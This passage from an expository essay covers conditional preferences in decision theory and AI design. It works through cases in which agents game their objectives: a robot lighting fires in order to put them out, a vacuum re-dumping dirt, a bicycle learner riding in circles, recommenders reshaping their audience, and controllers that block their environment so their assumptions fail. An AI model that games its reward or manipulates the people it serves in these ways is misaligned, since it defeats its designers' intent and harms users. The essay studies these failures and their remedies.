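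It also makes the theory much less informative. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She might value apples more than oranges, or she might assign a utility of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases, and we can't tell which from her behaviour. To predict what an agent will do about P, we therefore need to know what its utility function rewards. Functions that reward results are common because people want machines to produce results.

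A designer could also combine the two kinds of score. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* sketches an AI that rates each plan on its results and on how well it fits the idea that humans remain in control. A commenter asked whether such an AI might still prefer plans that make people less likely to press its shutdown button. The formula gives a rough answer for the fire robot. Suppose its fallback value for results is 0, and it gets a bonus for each day it does nothing to influence fires. Arson scores 0.9 and sitting idle scores 0.009 plus the bonus, so the bonus must be more than 0.891 for the robot to prefer idling. If the robot earns a point for every fire it puts out, and can light ten small ones in a day, the bonus must be about ten times as large.

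## Conditional preference in decision theory

The fallback value determines how a day with a fire compares with a day without one. Decision theorists also define the value of a target supposing its condition holds, which doesn't require comparing the two kinds of day. This conditional value fits the manager's instruction fairly well, but two robots can assign the same one even if one robot starts fires and the other prevents them.

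### Desirability as an average

The definition builds on Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Jeffrey gave a number, its desirability, to every kind of proposition, including ones like "there is a fire today" that can come true in more than one way. A proposition's desirability is an average over the ways it could be true, with each weighted by its probability if the proposition is true. Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, state the rule for two propositions X and Y that can't both be true, writing V for desirability:

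$$V(X \text{ or } Y) = \Pr(X \mid X \text{ or } Y)\,V(X) + \Pr(Y \mid X \text{ or } Y)\,V(Y)$$

The manager's figure of −28 for a fire is an average of this kind, combining a 90% chance of a rescue worth −20 with a 10% chance of a blaze worth −100. A quiet day is worth 0.

Many decision theorists treat a proposition's desirability as its news value, meaning how welcome it would be to learn that it is true. Nobody is pleased or sorry to learn what was already certain, so by convention a proposition that is bound to be true, such as "there is a fire or there isn't", has desirability zero. With a 1% risk of fire, this convention adds 0.28 to each of the manager's figures and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

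### Subtracting the value of the condition

Learning that P and Q are both true is like learning P and then, with P already known, learning Q. So the desirability of both should equal the desirability of P plus whatever Q adds once P is given. Richard Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, defines conditional desirability accordingly (he is not the Ben Bradley who wrote about Tom's supper):

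$$V(Q \mid P) = V(P \text{ and } Q) - V(P)$$

For the manager's robot, the desirability of the routine running, conditional on a fire, is −20 − (−28) = 8. A rescue is worse than a quiet day, but once there is a fire, it is good news that the routine has run.

The arsonist robot scored 1 for a rescue and 0 for anything else. If we multiply its scores by 80, the gap between a rescue and a blaze becomes the same as the manager's, and the two robots compare as follows:

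| | Manager's robot | Arsonist robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue | −20 | 80 |
| Blaze | −100 | 0 |
| Quiet day | 0 | 0 |
| Fire, on average | −28 | 72 |
| Routine runs, given a fire | 8 | 8 |
| Routine fails, given a fire | −72 | −72 |

The last two rows agree because the subtraction removes the value of the fire itself. Bradley makes the same point about rain in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* (2022), a reply to critics. The conditional desirability of getting wet, given that it will rain, measures the difference that getting wet makes when it rains, not the desirability of rain.

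If Q is P itself, the formula gives V(P) − V(P) = 0. So on Bradley's account, an agent should neither desire an event nor be averse to it under the supposition that it will occur. He compares this with conditional probability. The probability of rain given rain is always 1, however unlikely rain was beforehand.

Both robots are therefore neutral about a fire, given that there is one. But a robot deciding whether to open the solvent cupboard doesn't take a fire as given. It compares the value of a fire, −28 for one robot and 72 for the other, with the value of a quiet day, which is 0, so the two robots make opposite choices.

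In *Conditional desirability* (1999), Bradley described conditional attitudes as the parts of an agent's present attitudes that come from considering the possibility of P. He rejected the view that they are the attitudes the agent would have after learning that P is true. For example, a woman who wants her friends to shoot her if she becomes a zombie wants this now, and she presumably won't want it as a zombie.

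### Joyce's objection

The decision theorist James M. Joyce thinks that an event can be good or bad even when we suppose that it will occur. This is intuitively attractive, since someone who supposes that war will break out can still think of it as a disaster. Joyce measures the desirability of P and Q together, without subtracting anything for P. If we suppose that there is a fire, the situation then has a value of −28 for the manager's robot and 72 for the arsonist robot.

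Joyce also argues that agents need such a measure to choose between acts. His example is a choice between birdwatching and surfing when you don't know whether your friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit. He thinks you should compare how good things are on the supposition that you go birdwatching with how good they are on the supposition that you go surfing. Bradley's measure doesn't allow this comparison, because it assigns zero to each act on the supposition that you perform it.

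Bradley replies that you can choose without comparing values across suppositions. Suppose birdwatching is worth 10 with binoculars and 2 with a wetsuit, while surfing is worth 1 with binoculars and 8 with a wetsuit. Whatever you do, you have a 0.6 chance of getting binoculars and a 0.4 chance of getting a wetsuit. Birdwatching is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 on average, and surfing is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 8 = 3.8. Bradley interprets this calculation as evaluating two different situations from your present standpoint. Joyce accepts the calculation and would also choose birdwatching, but he interprets it as evaluating the status quo under two suppositions.

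So the disagreement between Bradley and Joyce doesn't affect what the robots do. Bradley's measure is closer to the meaning of "if there is a fire, put it out", because it ranks putting a fire out above letting it burn and doesn't measure whether having a fire is good or bad. Joyce's measure keeps the information that a robot uses to decide whether to light a fire, but Bradley's agents also have that information in their unconditional desirabilities.

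*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend 2026) proves a theorem that supports calculating the value of Q given P by subtraction, as the value of P with Q minus the value of P. The theorem assumes that the value of Q given P depends only on those two values and rises with the first. It also assumes that adding a constant to every utility leaves the value of Q given P unchanged, and that multiplying every utility by a positive number multiplies it by the same number. With a further smoothness condition, the difference is the only possible formula, up to a choice of unit. This rules out dividing one value by the other, for instance, because the ratio changes when the zero of the scale moves. The theorem doesn't refute Joyce, because his measure shifts with the scale as any ordinary utility does, and the theorem excludes such measures by assumption.

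### The value of an "if"

Bradley's 2006 theory also defines a desirability for the whole conditional prospect "if P, then Q", which is the conditional desirability of Q given P multiplied by the probability of P. With a 1% risk of fire, "if there is a fire, the routine runs" is worth 0.01 × 8 = 0.08 to either robot. At $1,000 a unit, that is $80 a day, which is what pumps that never fail were worth to the manager's robot.

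Unlike the value of the conditional prospect, the values of the two substitutes for the conditional goal depend on how much a robot likes fires. If we set zero at the value each robot expects from an ordinary day, the news that there is a fire and the routine runs is worth −19.72 to the manager's robot and 79.28 to the arsonist robot. The news that there is no fire or the routine runs is worth about 0.1 to the manager's robot and almost nothing to the arsonist robot.

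The product grows with the probability of a fire. A guarantee that the pumps will work is therefore worth more in a building with bad wiring, but that is no reason to damage the wiring. If a programmer mistakenly used the product as the robot's score, the robot could raise it from 0.08 to 8 by starting a fire.

Plans contain conditionals too, and Jeffrey's averages can rank plans wrongly if a theorist reads these as material conditionals. Suppose a robot can follow a basic plan, worth −30 if there is a fire and −1 if not, or a thorough plan, worth −20 if there is a fire and 0 if not. The thorough plan is better either way. But if robots with thorough plans mostly work in buildings with bad wiring, learning that the robot follows the thorough plan might raise the chance of a fire to a half, while learning that it follows the basic one leaves it at 1%. Jeffrey's averages would then favor the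 basic plan, at −1.29 against −10 for the thorough one.

The robot would choose the cheap plan and regret it whether or not there was a fire. Huttegger and Rothfus call this dynamic inconsistency, because the agent ranks one plan highest and then, at a later stage, no longer wants to continue with it. They get a better result with conditionals of Bradley's kind. If they value both plans using the robot's present 1% risk of fire, the thorough plan is worth −0.2 and the cheap one is still worth −1.29.

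### Preferences with other things equal

Few people can assign precise numerical desirabilities, so AI researchers have looked for ways to state conditional preferences without numbers. One well-known method is the CP-net, short for "conditional preference network", which Boutilier and four colleagues described in a 2004 paper. A CP-net is a diagram with a table for each variable, and arrows show which variables each preference depends on. Each line of a table ranks a variable's values given particular values of the variables that point to it, with everything else equal.

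The host's instruction about tea needs an arrow from "guest" to "tea" and two lines in the table for tea. If a guest comes, tea is better than no tea; if nobody comes, no tea is better. Suppose her reclusive neighbour has the same preferences about tea, and that we leave the table for guests blank. Both of these utility functions fit the CP-net:

| Outcome | Host | Recluse |
|---|---|---|
| Guest and tea | 10 | 3 |
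| Guest, no tea | 3 | 0 |
| Tea, but no guest | −1 | 9 |
| Neither | 0 | 10 |

The host prefers having a guest and the recluse prefers having none, whether or not there is tea. An assistant that knew only the CP-net could serve either of them correctly once a guest arrived, but it couldn't tell whether to invite one.

A standard CP-net doesn't allow blank tables, so the person building it has to fill in the table for guests. Entering indifference to keep the table neutral leads to a contradiction. If she is indifferent to guests with everything else equal, a guest with tea is exactly as good as tea with no guest, and a guest without tea is exactly as good as neither. Her preference about tea must then be the same whether or not anyone comes, so it isn't conditional on guests.

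The robot with a fallback value equal to its chance of success was neutral in a weaker sense. It preferred a rescue to a quiet day and a quiet day to a blaze with no rescue, and these preferences cancelled out on average. This balance depends on probabilities, which a CP-net doesn't contain.

### When two statements imply a third

In Boutilier's earlier logic of conditional goals, "if P, then ideally Q" constrains only the best situations where P is true. The logic doesn't require a preference table for P, but a few statements can still together imply a preference about P that nobody stated.

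Suppose someone would ideally leave the umbrella at home, but would ideally have it if it rains. Then ideally it doesn't rain. The best situations contain no umbrella. If it rained in one of them, that situation would also be among the best rainy ones, and those do contain an umbrella. In the same way, a manager who tells the robot "if there is a fire, ideally the routine runs" and later adds "ideally the routine doesn't run" has implied that ideally there is no fire, though he may only have been thinking about the routine's effect on his carpets.

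Sometimes the implied preference is one the speaker would reject. Boutilier adds to the example that, when driving in the rain, the speaker would ideally have no umbrella. Together with "if it rains, ideally I have my umbrella", this implies that if it rains, the speaker would ideally walk to work. A robot trying to satisfy that preference might hide the car keys. Boutilier suggests that people who say such things often expect to be unable to drive and are stating what they want given that expectation.

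Boutilier uses System Z to fill in what the stated preferences leave open. It ranks every situation as highly as those preferences allow. If the only stated preference is "if there is a fire, ideally the routine runs", a blaze ranks lowest, and a rescue, a false alarm and a quiet day tie at the top. The material-conditional goal produces the same ranking, so System Z gives a robot with unreliable pumps a reason to prevent fires.

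Boutilier defends the default by arguing that an agent should have no biases its user never expressed. He notes that Tan and Pearl instead wanted unmentioned situations to tend towards indifference, but his rankings have no neutral point that would allow this. With either default, the method supplies the missing comparison.

### Facts about the world and facts about tastes

Shoham (1997), in *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks*, points out that "given" can introduce two different kinds of condition. A meal-planning program might estimate how much John would enjoy beef given that the starter is salmon mousse, which is a fact about the meal, or given that John is a vegetarian, which is a fact about his preferences.

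For the second kind, Shoham uses a ratio, as in conditional probability. He imagines someone who values only cars and gets 0.1 of his total satisfaction from a Rolls-Royce, 0.2 from a Maserati and 0.7 from a Ford. If we learn that this person gets no pleasure from British cars, the Ford's share becomes 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78. The ratio works because these numbers are shares of a total that always adds up to 1, so their zero point is fixed.

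Because the shares always add up to 1, they can't show whether the man would be better off with different tastes. If he owned all three cars and stopped enjoying the Rolls-Royce, he might well be less satisfied, but his new shares would still add up to 1. A program that could influence his tastes would need to compare his satisfaction under different tastes, just as the fire robot needs a value for a quiet day.

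### What the agent will do once the condition holds

The figure of −28 for a fire depends on the robot running its routine. Pearl warns that averaging utilities over the ways a proposition could be true treats the agent as "totally passive until Nature selects a world", ignoring anything the agent could do in response. For example, "Joe went to get his gun" is less terrible news for someone who can leave in the next taxi than for someone who stays put.

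If we assume that nobody responds to a fire, a fire is worth −100 to the manager's robot. The robot would then pay up to $1,000 a day to remove a 1% risk of fire, when the true figure is $280. For the arsonist robot, an unanswered fire is worth 0, the same as a quiet day, so it has no reason to start one if it assumes it won't respond. When it takes its own response into account, the value of a fire rises to 72, which gives it a reason to start one. Better planning can therefore create an incentive to bring about the condition without changing the robot's utilities.

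Pearl's account of "you ought to do A if C" simplifies by treating A as the agent's last action, or by assuming that the utilities already reflect whatever follows. He acknowledges that this doesn't work for actions that an agent chooses only because they make later actions possible. Lighting a fire in order to put it out is such an action.

### Causal limits on conditional value

CP-nets and similar diagrams record whatever preferences a person has. Vassend argues that beliefs about causes should limit which conditional preferences a person has. For example, people value a headache pill more when they have a headache because they think it relieves headaches. If they discovered that the pill did nothing, its value to them should no longer depend on whether their head hurts.

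Vassend's general principle applies to a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Once we hold a variable's direct effects fixed, its remaining value should not depend on anything else in the diagram, except possibly its causes. For example, suppose an antibiotic can relieve symptoms or trigger an adverse reaction, and some patients have a risk factor for the reaction. If we know whether a patient got relief and whether she had the reaction, the risk factor should make no further difference to how we value having given her the drug.

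The principle requires the diagram to include every shared effect. Someone may value orange juice independently of her medication until she learns that together they make her ill. When a doctor adds the illness to the diagram, the patient has to assign it a value and reconsider only the values of the juice and the medication, given their effects. This could help designers who move a machine into a new setting, since they would know which of its utilities to revise.

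The principle doesn't settle whether a robot should want its condition to hold. It lets causes matter, so the manager may treat a fire the robot lit differently from one that began in the wiring, but he doesn't have to. Vassend also states that the principle constrains conditional utilities, not expected utilities.

The arsonist robot satisfies this condition. In its diagram, "there is a fire" and "the routine runs" both have arrows to "a fire has been put out", and the robot values only this last event. Once we fix whether a fire has been put out, neither the fire nor the routine has any further value to the robot. The robot still gains by lighting a fire, because without one there is nothing to put out.

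## Agents that bring the condition about

The arsonist robot is an invented example of an old worry in artificial intelligence. In a footnote to their widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) imagined a cleaning agent whose designers measure its success by the amount of dirt it cleans up. They warned that a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score. The study notes *Russell Norvig Chapter 02* give another version, in which the agent cleans up and dumps the same dirt over and over.

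The floor's owners presumably want something like "if the floor is dirty, clean it". The condition is that the floor is dirty, and the target is that the agent collects the dirt. A score that gives points for each load of dirt collected and none otherwise has a fallback value of 0, so the agent can earn points only when the floor is dirty.

### Collecting the same dirt ten times

Suppose a room has five squares with one scoop of dirt on each. A robot takes a minute to clean a square. It can also empty its bag, which takes another minute and spreads the five scoops back over the five squares. A round of cleaning and dumping takes six minutes, so the robot can complete ten rounds in an hour. A second robot cleans the room once and stops.

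One possible score gives a point for each scoop collected. Another gives a point, at the end of each minute, for each square that is clean at that moment. The running totals are:

| Score and behaviour | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt collected, cleans once | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Dirt collected, cleans and dumps | 5 | 10 | 15 | 50 |
| Clean floor, cleans once | 20 | 50 | 80 | 290 |
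| Clean floor, cleans and dumps | 15 | 30 | 45 | 150 |

The robot that dumps its dirt does ten times as well over the hour by the first score, but only about half as well by the second. This is because each round earns 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 points by the second score, while a floor that stays clean earns 30 in the same time.

Russell and Norvig said that the designer really wants to measure how clean the floor is, but that this is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt. This helps explain why people choose scores like the weight of the dirt. Weighing a bag is easy, whereas checking the floor means looking at all of it, including the places where the robot has done nothing.

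A designer who wants to keep scoring the robot by the dirt it collects could subtract a point for every scoop it empties from its bag, so that each round would gain five points and lose five. But this penalty wouldn't affect Russell and Norvig's original agent, which fetches its dirt from outside, or a robot that props the door open on a windy day.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

The vacuum cleaner is a thought experiment, but an actual learning program did something similar. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward.

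In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around its starting point. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function," they wrote, as quoted in Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

The bicycle earned reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal. It then moved away without penalty on the other half, which gave it more distance to earn reward for covering. To keep earning reward, the agent needed more distance in this case and more dirt in the case of the floor, though neither Randløv and Alstrøm nor the floor's owner had asked for them.

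Klassen reduces the problem to four places in a row, with the goal after the last one. Each move between neighbouring places loses the agent 1 point, and the final move to the goal earns 100. From the first place, riding straight to the goal is worth −3 + 100 = 97. To help the agent learn, a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move forward between the four places. The direct ride is now worth 106, but moving back one place and then forward again earns −1 + 2 = 1. Since there is no deadline, one more detour always adds a point, and the agent never has a reason to finish.

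Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which can be higher for states closer to the goal. The bonus for moving from *s* to *s′* is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ, the discount factor, is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now.

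In Klassen's example, γ is 1, the potentials of the four places are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal's potential is also 9. A move forward still gets a bonus of 3, but a move back now loses 3. A detour therefore earns (−1 − 3) + (−1 + 3) = −2, the same total as before there were any bonuses. When γ is 1, the bonuses along any route add up to the potential at its end minus the potential at its start. The sum is zero for any route that ends where it began, and 9 for any route from the first place to the goal, however long.

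With discounting, the proof compares the actions available in a given state. If Q(*s*, *a*) is the best total the agent can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, the bonuses change it to

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

They lower the value of every action in that state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that the same equation holds for any policy (a rule for choosing actions), so good but imperfect policies also stay good. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling the rewards, may make an inferior policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their work by characterising all the changes that preserve the best policies in a particular task.

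Potential-based bonuses can speed up learning without changing which behavior is best, because they have the same effect as different initial estimates. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potentials added to its initial estimates.

This guarantee preserves the original goal, so it doesn't help when that goal is the problem. Randløv and Alstrøm wanted their agent to reach the goal, and only their bonus favoured going in circles. If a vacuum cleaner's basic reward is for dirt collected, dumping dirt and collecting it again remains its best policy even with potential-based bonuses.

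The fire robot has the same difficulty. A designer could apply that accounting by subtracting a point when a fire starts and returning it when the robot puts the fire out. With pumps that work nine times out of ten, arson would score −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 on average instead of 0.9. But this replaces the robot's goal. Putting out a fire and having no fire now both score 0, and failing to put out a fire scores −1, which is the material-conditional goal on a different scale.

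### Learners that change their own inputs

An agent can also influence the situations it will face even if its designers didn't intend it to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, considered a program that recommends news articles and is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience so that the remaining users are easier to predict. Its designers want it to predict well for whoever uses it, but the score rewards accurate predictions even when the program achieves them by changing its audience.

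Krueger and colleagues distinguished having an incentive from acting on it. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the agent's score. It is *revealed* if the agent would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the agent behaves that way. If a robot earns points for putting out fires, an incentive to light them is present from the start, but it could stay hidden if the training method never connects lighting a fire with the points earned later for putting it out.

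They built two simple tests to find out when training reveals such incentives. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so the best honest prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error on the first number and removes the variance of the second from the next round's error, so it lowers total error over time if that variance is greater than 0.25.

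In the other test, the agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. After cooperating, it earns 0 for cooperating again and ½ for defecting. After defecting, it earns −1 for cooperating and −½ for defecting again. Defecting therefore always raises the current round's reward by ½ and lowers the next round's by 1. The designers set the discount factor to 0, so the agent should maximize only the current round's reward and always defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test, because it is giving up present reward to improve the situation it will face next.

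Learners given ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then randomly adjusts settings such as learning speed. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, and shorter intervals made failure more likely. Although the score was the same as before, a learner that had improved its own future inputs tended to perform better by the time the learners were compared, so the procedure copied it.

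An agent can also fail without anything selecting for long-term results. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, without a population and with the discount factor still at 0. In three of five runs, the rate of cooperation stayed at around 80–90%. This learner usually repeats its last action, so most of its cooperation follows cooperation, when the reward is 0, and most of its defection follows defection, when the reward is −½. Its estimates mix up the effect of an action with the situations in which it usually takes that action, so cooperation can look about as good as defection.

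They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of improving an environment goes to another learner. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with small populations and very short intervals.

Krueger and colleagues' third experiment was a toy news service with several types of user. Showing users an article on a topic always increased their interest in that topic, and users were more likely to return if the top article interested them. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the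 audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

Krueger and colleagues point out that they built these shifts into the environment, so the audience would have changed to some extent under any recommender. The evidence comes from comparing the two training methods. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy, but only above 60% accuracy; below that, it caused less. This suggests that a recommender has to be fairly good at its task before it can exploit its influence on the audience. Context swapping, which had worked in the simple tests, didn't work here.

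### Is the fire an aim or a side effect?

Any recommender affects its readers, so a change in them doesn't by itself show that the recommender was aiming at it. Similarly, a robot can start a fire by accident while welding a pipe. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Tom Everitt and colleagues address the difference between causing a change and aiming at it with the idea of an *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if controlling that variable is a way for it to gain utility.

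In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, an agent can have an incentive to change a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to the variable, and from there to its utility. A recommender whose utility is the number of clicks has a path from its choice of articles through the users' opinions to their clicks, so it may gain by changing those opinions. If its designers instead define its utility as the clicks predicted from the users' original opinions, there is no such path, and the recommender gains nothing by changing opinions, though it still can.

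The diagram shows where an incentive could exist, and the utilities determine whether it does and in which direction. For the arsonist robot, a path leads from lighting the solvents, through the fire, to its score. The manager's robot, which loses utility from every fire, also has a path from its decisions through the fire to its utility. Both robots therefore have an instrumental control incentive on the fire, but the arsonist uses its control to start fires and the manager's robot uses its control to prevent them.

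Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test for whether an agent intends to cause a particular outcome by its action. It does if some other action would be just as good for the agent if that action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the money were going to arrive anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so its destruction is a side effect, even if he knew it would happen.

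The arsonist robot expects to score 0.9 by lighting a fire and 0.009 by sitting idle. If a fire were certain to break out anyway, idling would also score 0.9, and the robot would no longer have a reason to light one. By the test, then, the robot intends to cause the fire in the original case.

The robot's fire also blackens the ceiling, but this is a side effect. If the ceiling were going to turn black whatever the robot did, idling would still be worth only 0.009, so the robot would still light the fire. If a robot starts a fire while welding a leaking pipe, the fire itself is the side effect. The robot would go on welding even if a fire were guaranteed, because a fire wouldn't mend the pipe.

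The test also applies when the arsonist robot leaves the frayed cable unreported. Suppose the cable raises today's risk of fire to 30%. Not reporting it is worth 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, while reporting it returns the risk to 1% and is worth 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. If the fires that the cable would have caused were going to happen even after a report, reporting would also be worth 0.27. So the robot intends those fires even though it doesn't light them.

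Ward and colleagues refine the test for agents with several reasons. In one example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her tax, and no single benefit would make her give. They therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would together make another action just as good. This set includes all three benefits but not the newsletter the charity sends her.

They also restrict intentions to the circumstances in which the outcome contributes to the agent's reason for acting, again keeping the set as small as possible. On days when its pumps fail, the fire robot gains nothing from a fire, so the smallest set excludes those days. Taken literally, the final definition then implies that if the robot lights a fire and the pumps fail, it didn't intentionally cause that fire. Most people would say that an arsonist whose hose bursts still meant to start the fire, and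 the simpler test gives that answer.

### Testing machines by their behaviour

Nobody can read a complicated program's expected utilities from the outside, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test, in which an experimenter guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes its policy. They apply it to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent that had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right, it still went to the end of the level, so collecting the coin hadn't been its reason for going there. Agents that had trained with coins in many places did change course.

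Ward and colleagues tried similar demonstrations with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. In one, they told it to make the user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. When the user mentioned a banana first, it stopped hinting. They then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. It steered the conversation towards monkeys, then moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey".

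This demonstration shows a language model bringing about a condition that it needs for its goal. But the goal of getting the user to say a word was unconditional, and the prompt specified which step had to come first. Getting the user to say "monkey" was an enabling condition of that goal, like Elvira's search for Don Giovanni. The demonstration doesn't show what a model would do if the instruction were "if the user says 'monkey', get her to say 'banana'".

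Another demonstration shows how the behavioural test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made the model recognise what the text was about, or led it to give more weight to avoiding harm relative to being helpful. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee the intended outcome, that the user would know how to make C-4.

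The result of the behavioural test can also depend on whether the agent is allowed to learn again after the change. Suppose an experimenter fixed the situation of the Q-learner that kept cooperating with itself, so that every round counted as following cooperation. Defecting would then earn ½ and cooperating 0. Given time to learn, the Q-learner would switch to defecting, and by the behavioural test it would count as having cooperated in order to improve its next situation. But it never calculated the effect of its action on the next round. If the experimenter froze its policy instead, it couldn't switch, and it wouldn't count as having that intention. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it fits best when a system behaves like a rational agent.

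A manufacturer could still use the test on the fire robot. It would put the robot in a simulated building with solvents, give it time to learn, and count the fires it starts. Then it would repeat the trial in a building where a fire breaks out every day anyway. If the robot starts fires only in the first building, it was probably starting them to have something to put out. Lighting solvents should carry a small penalty in both trials, since otherwise the robot would have no reason to stop in the second. If the robot earns a point for every fire it puts out, the second building must have as many fires as the robot would have lit, because one guaranteed fire wouldn't remove its reason to light another.

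## Controllers that prevent the condition

A robot with the material-conditional goal, whose fallback value is 1, has the opposite incentive from the arsonist because it does best if its condition never holds. Software engineers meet this incentive in reactive synthesis, in which a tool automatically builds a controller from a description of its task. The description consists of assumptions about how the environment behaves and guarantees that the controller must achieve. The environment may include people, doors and other machines. The tool searches for a controller that makes the formula "assumptions imply guarantees" true whatever the environment does, and reports if none exists.

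Here P is that the assumptions hold, and Q is that the controller keeps its guarantees. The "imply" in the formula is the material conditional, so a controller that makes an assumption false counts as correct, just as the nurse could carry out the material version of her intention by killing her patient. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win as long as no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by working hard, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

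### A robot that keeps a door shut

*Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) describes a robot that has to patrol two rooms with a door between them. No controller could do this if the door stayed shut, so the designer assumes that the door is open again and again, for as long as the robot runs. The designer also assumes that the door never opens while the robot stands just inside it.

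Suppose the robot goes up to the closed door, stops just inside it and stays there:

1. If the door opens, it does so while the robot is standing next to it, which violates the second assumption.
2. If the door stays shut for ever, it is not open again and again, which violates the first.
3. So at least one assumption is false whatever the door does.
4. "Assumptions imply guarantees" is therefore true, although the robot never patrols anything.

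The designer could fix this case by letting the door stay shut while the robot is next to it. But Ehlers and colleagues point out that there can be many such cases, that they can be hard to find, and that a designer who had to list them all would lose the benefit of automatic synthesis. Dropping the assumptions doesn't work either, because then no controller can guarantee the patrol.

The environment can also be a person. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) gives the example of a flight stabiliser that adds small forces to the pilot's commands and must keep jitter low. It can only do this if the pilot's commands are well behaved, so the designer assumes that they are. But the pilot reacts to the forces on the aircraft, including those from the stabiliser. If the stabiliser's forces can provoke the pilot into violating this assumption, the stabiliser no longer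 has to keep jitter low.

### How often tools build such controllers

In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) write that synthesis tools such as slugs regularly produce controllers that violate assumptions. Ehlers, one of the developers of slugs, and colleagues say that current algorithms do so frequently.

Ehlers and colleagues used the synthesis tool slugs to build a controller for a robot patrolling a 15-by-8 grid that it shared with a moving obstacle. They assumed that the obstacle would eventually move away after standing next to the robot for a long time. Unless the robot was already very close to its goal, it sometimes went to corner the obstacle instead. A cornered obstacle can't move away, so the assumption fails and the robot never has to reach its goal.

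Majumdar and colleagues ran the standard algorithm on five mazes of different sizes, and every controller it produced blocked the other party. When they changed the rules so that the other party could jump over the robot, blocking became impossible and the same algorithm produced controllers that performed their task. These results show that the standard algorithm doesn't tend to avoid blocking when blocking is possible. The researchers built the mazes from an example of the problem, so the results don't measure how common the problem is in industrial specifications.

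The algorithm works backwards from positions in which the controller has won, and where it has a choice, it prefers moves found early in the calculation. A position in which the environment has no legal move counts as won from the start, so the algorithm may find a move that leads there before one that leads to the goal. It can therefore favour blocking without aiming to block. Blocking controllers can also be much simpler. In the smallest maze, the blocking controller had 10 states, while one that achieved the goal without blocking had 46.

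Some tools already close part of the loophole. Bloem and colleagues' 2014 paper considers a controller that must grant every request in the next time step. The assumptions are that requests keep coming forever and that nobody repeats a request before it has been granted. If the controller never grants anything, nobody may make a second request, so requests stop and an assumption is false. A stricter reading of "imply", used for a class of specifications called GR(1), rules this out by requiring the controller to meet its deadlines at least until the environment breaks a rule of the same kind. But if the controller only has to grant each request *eventually*, it never misses a deadline and can again grant nothing.

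### The desirability matrix

In the same paper, Bloem and colleagues describe what a specification rewards with a "desirability matrix", which assigns a number to each of the four combinations of assumptions and guarantees. They give several versions. One represents the standard formula, one represents controllers that should keep working after an assumption fails, and one represents controllers that cooperate with their environment:

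| Outcome | Standard | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
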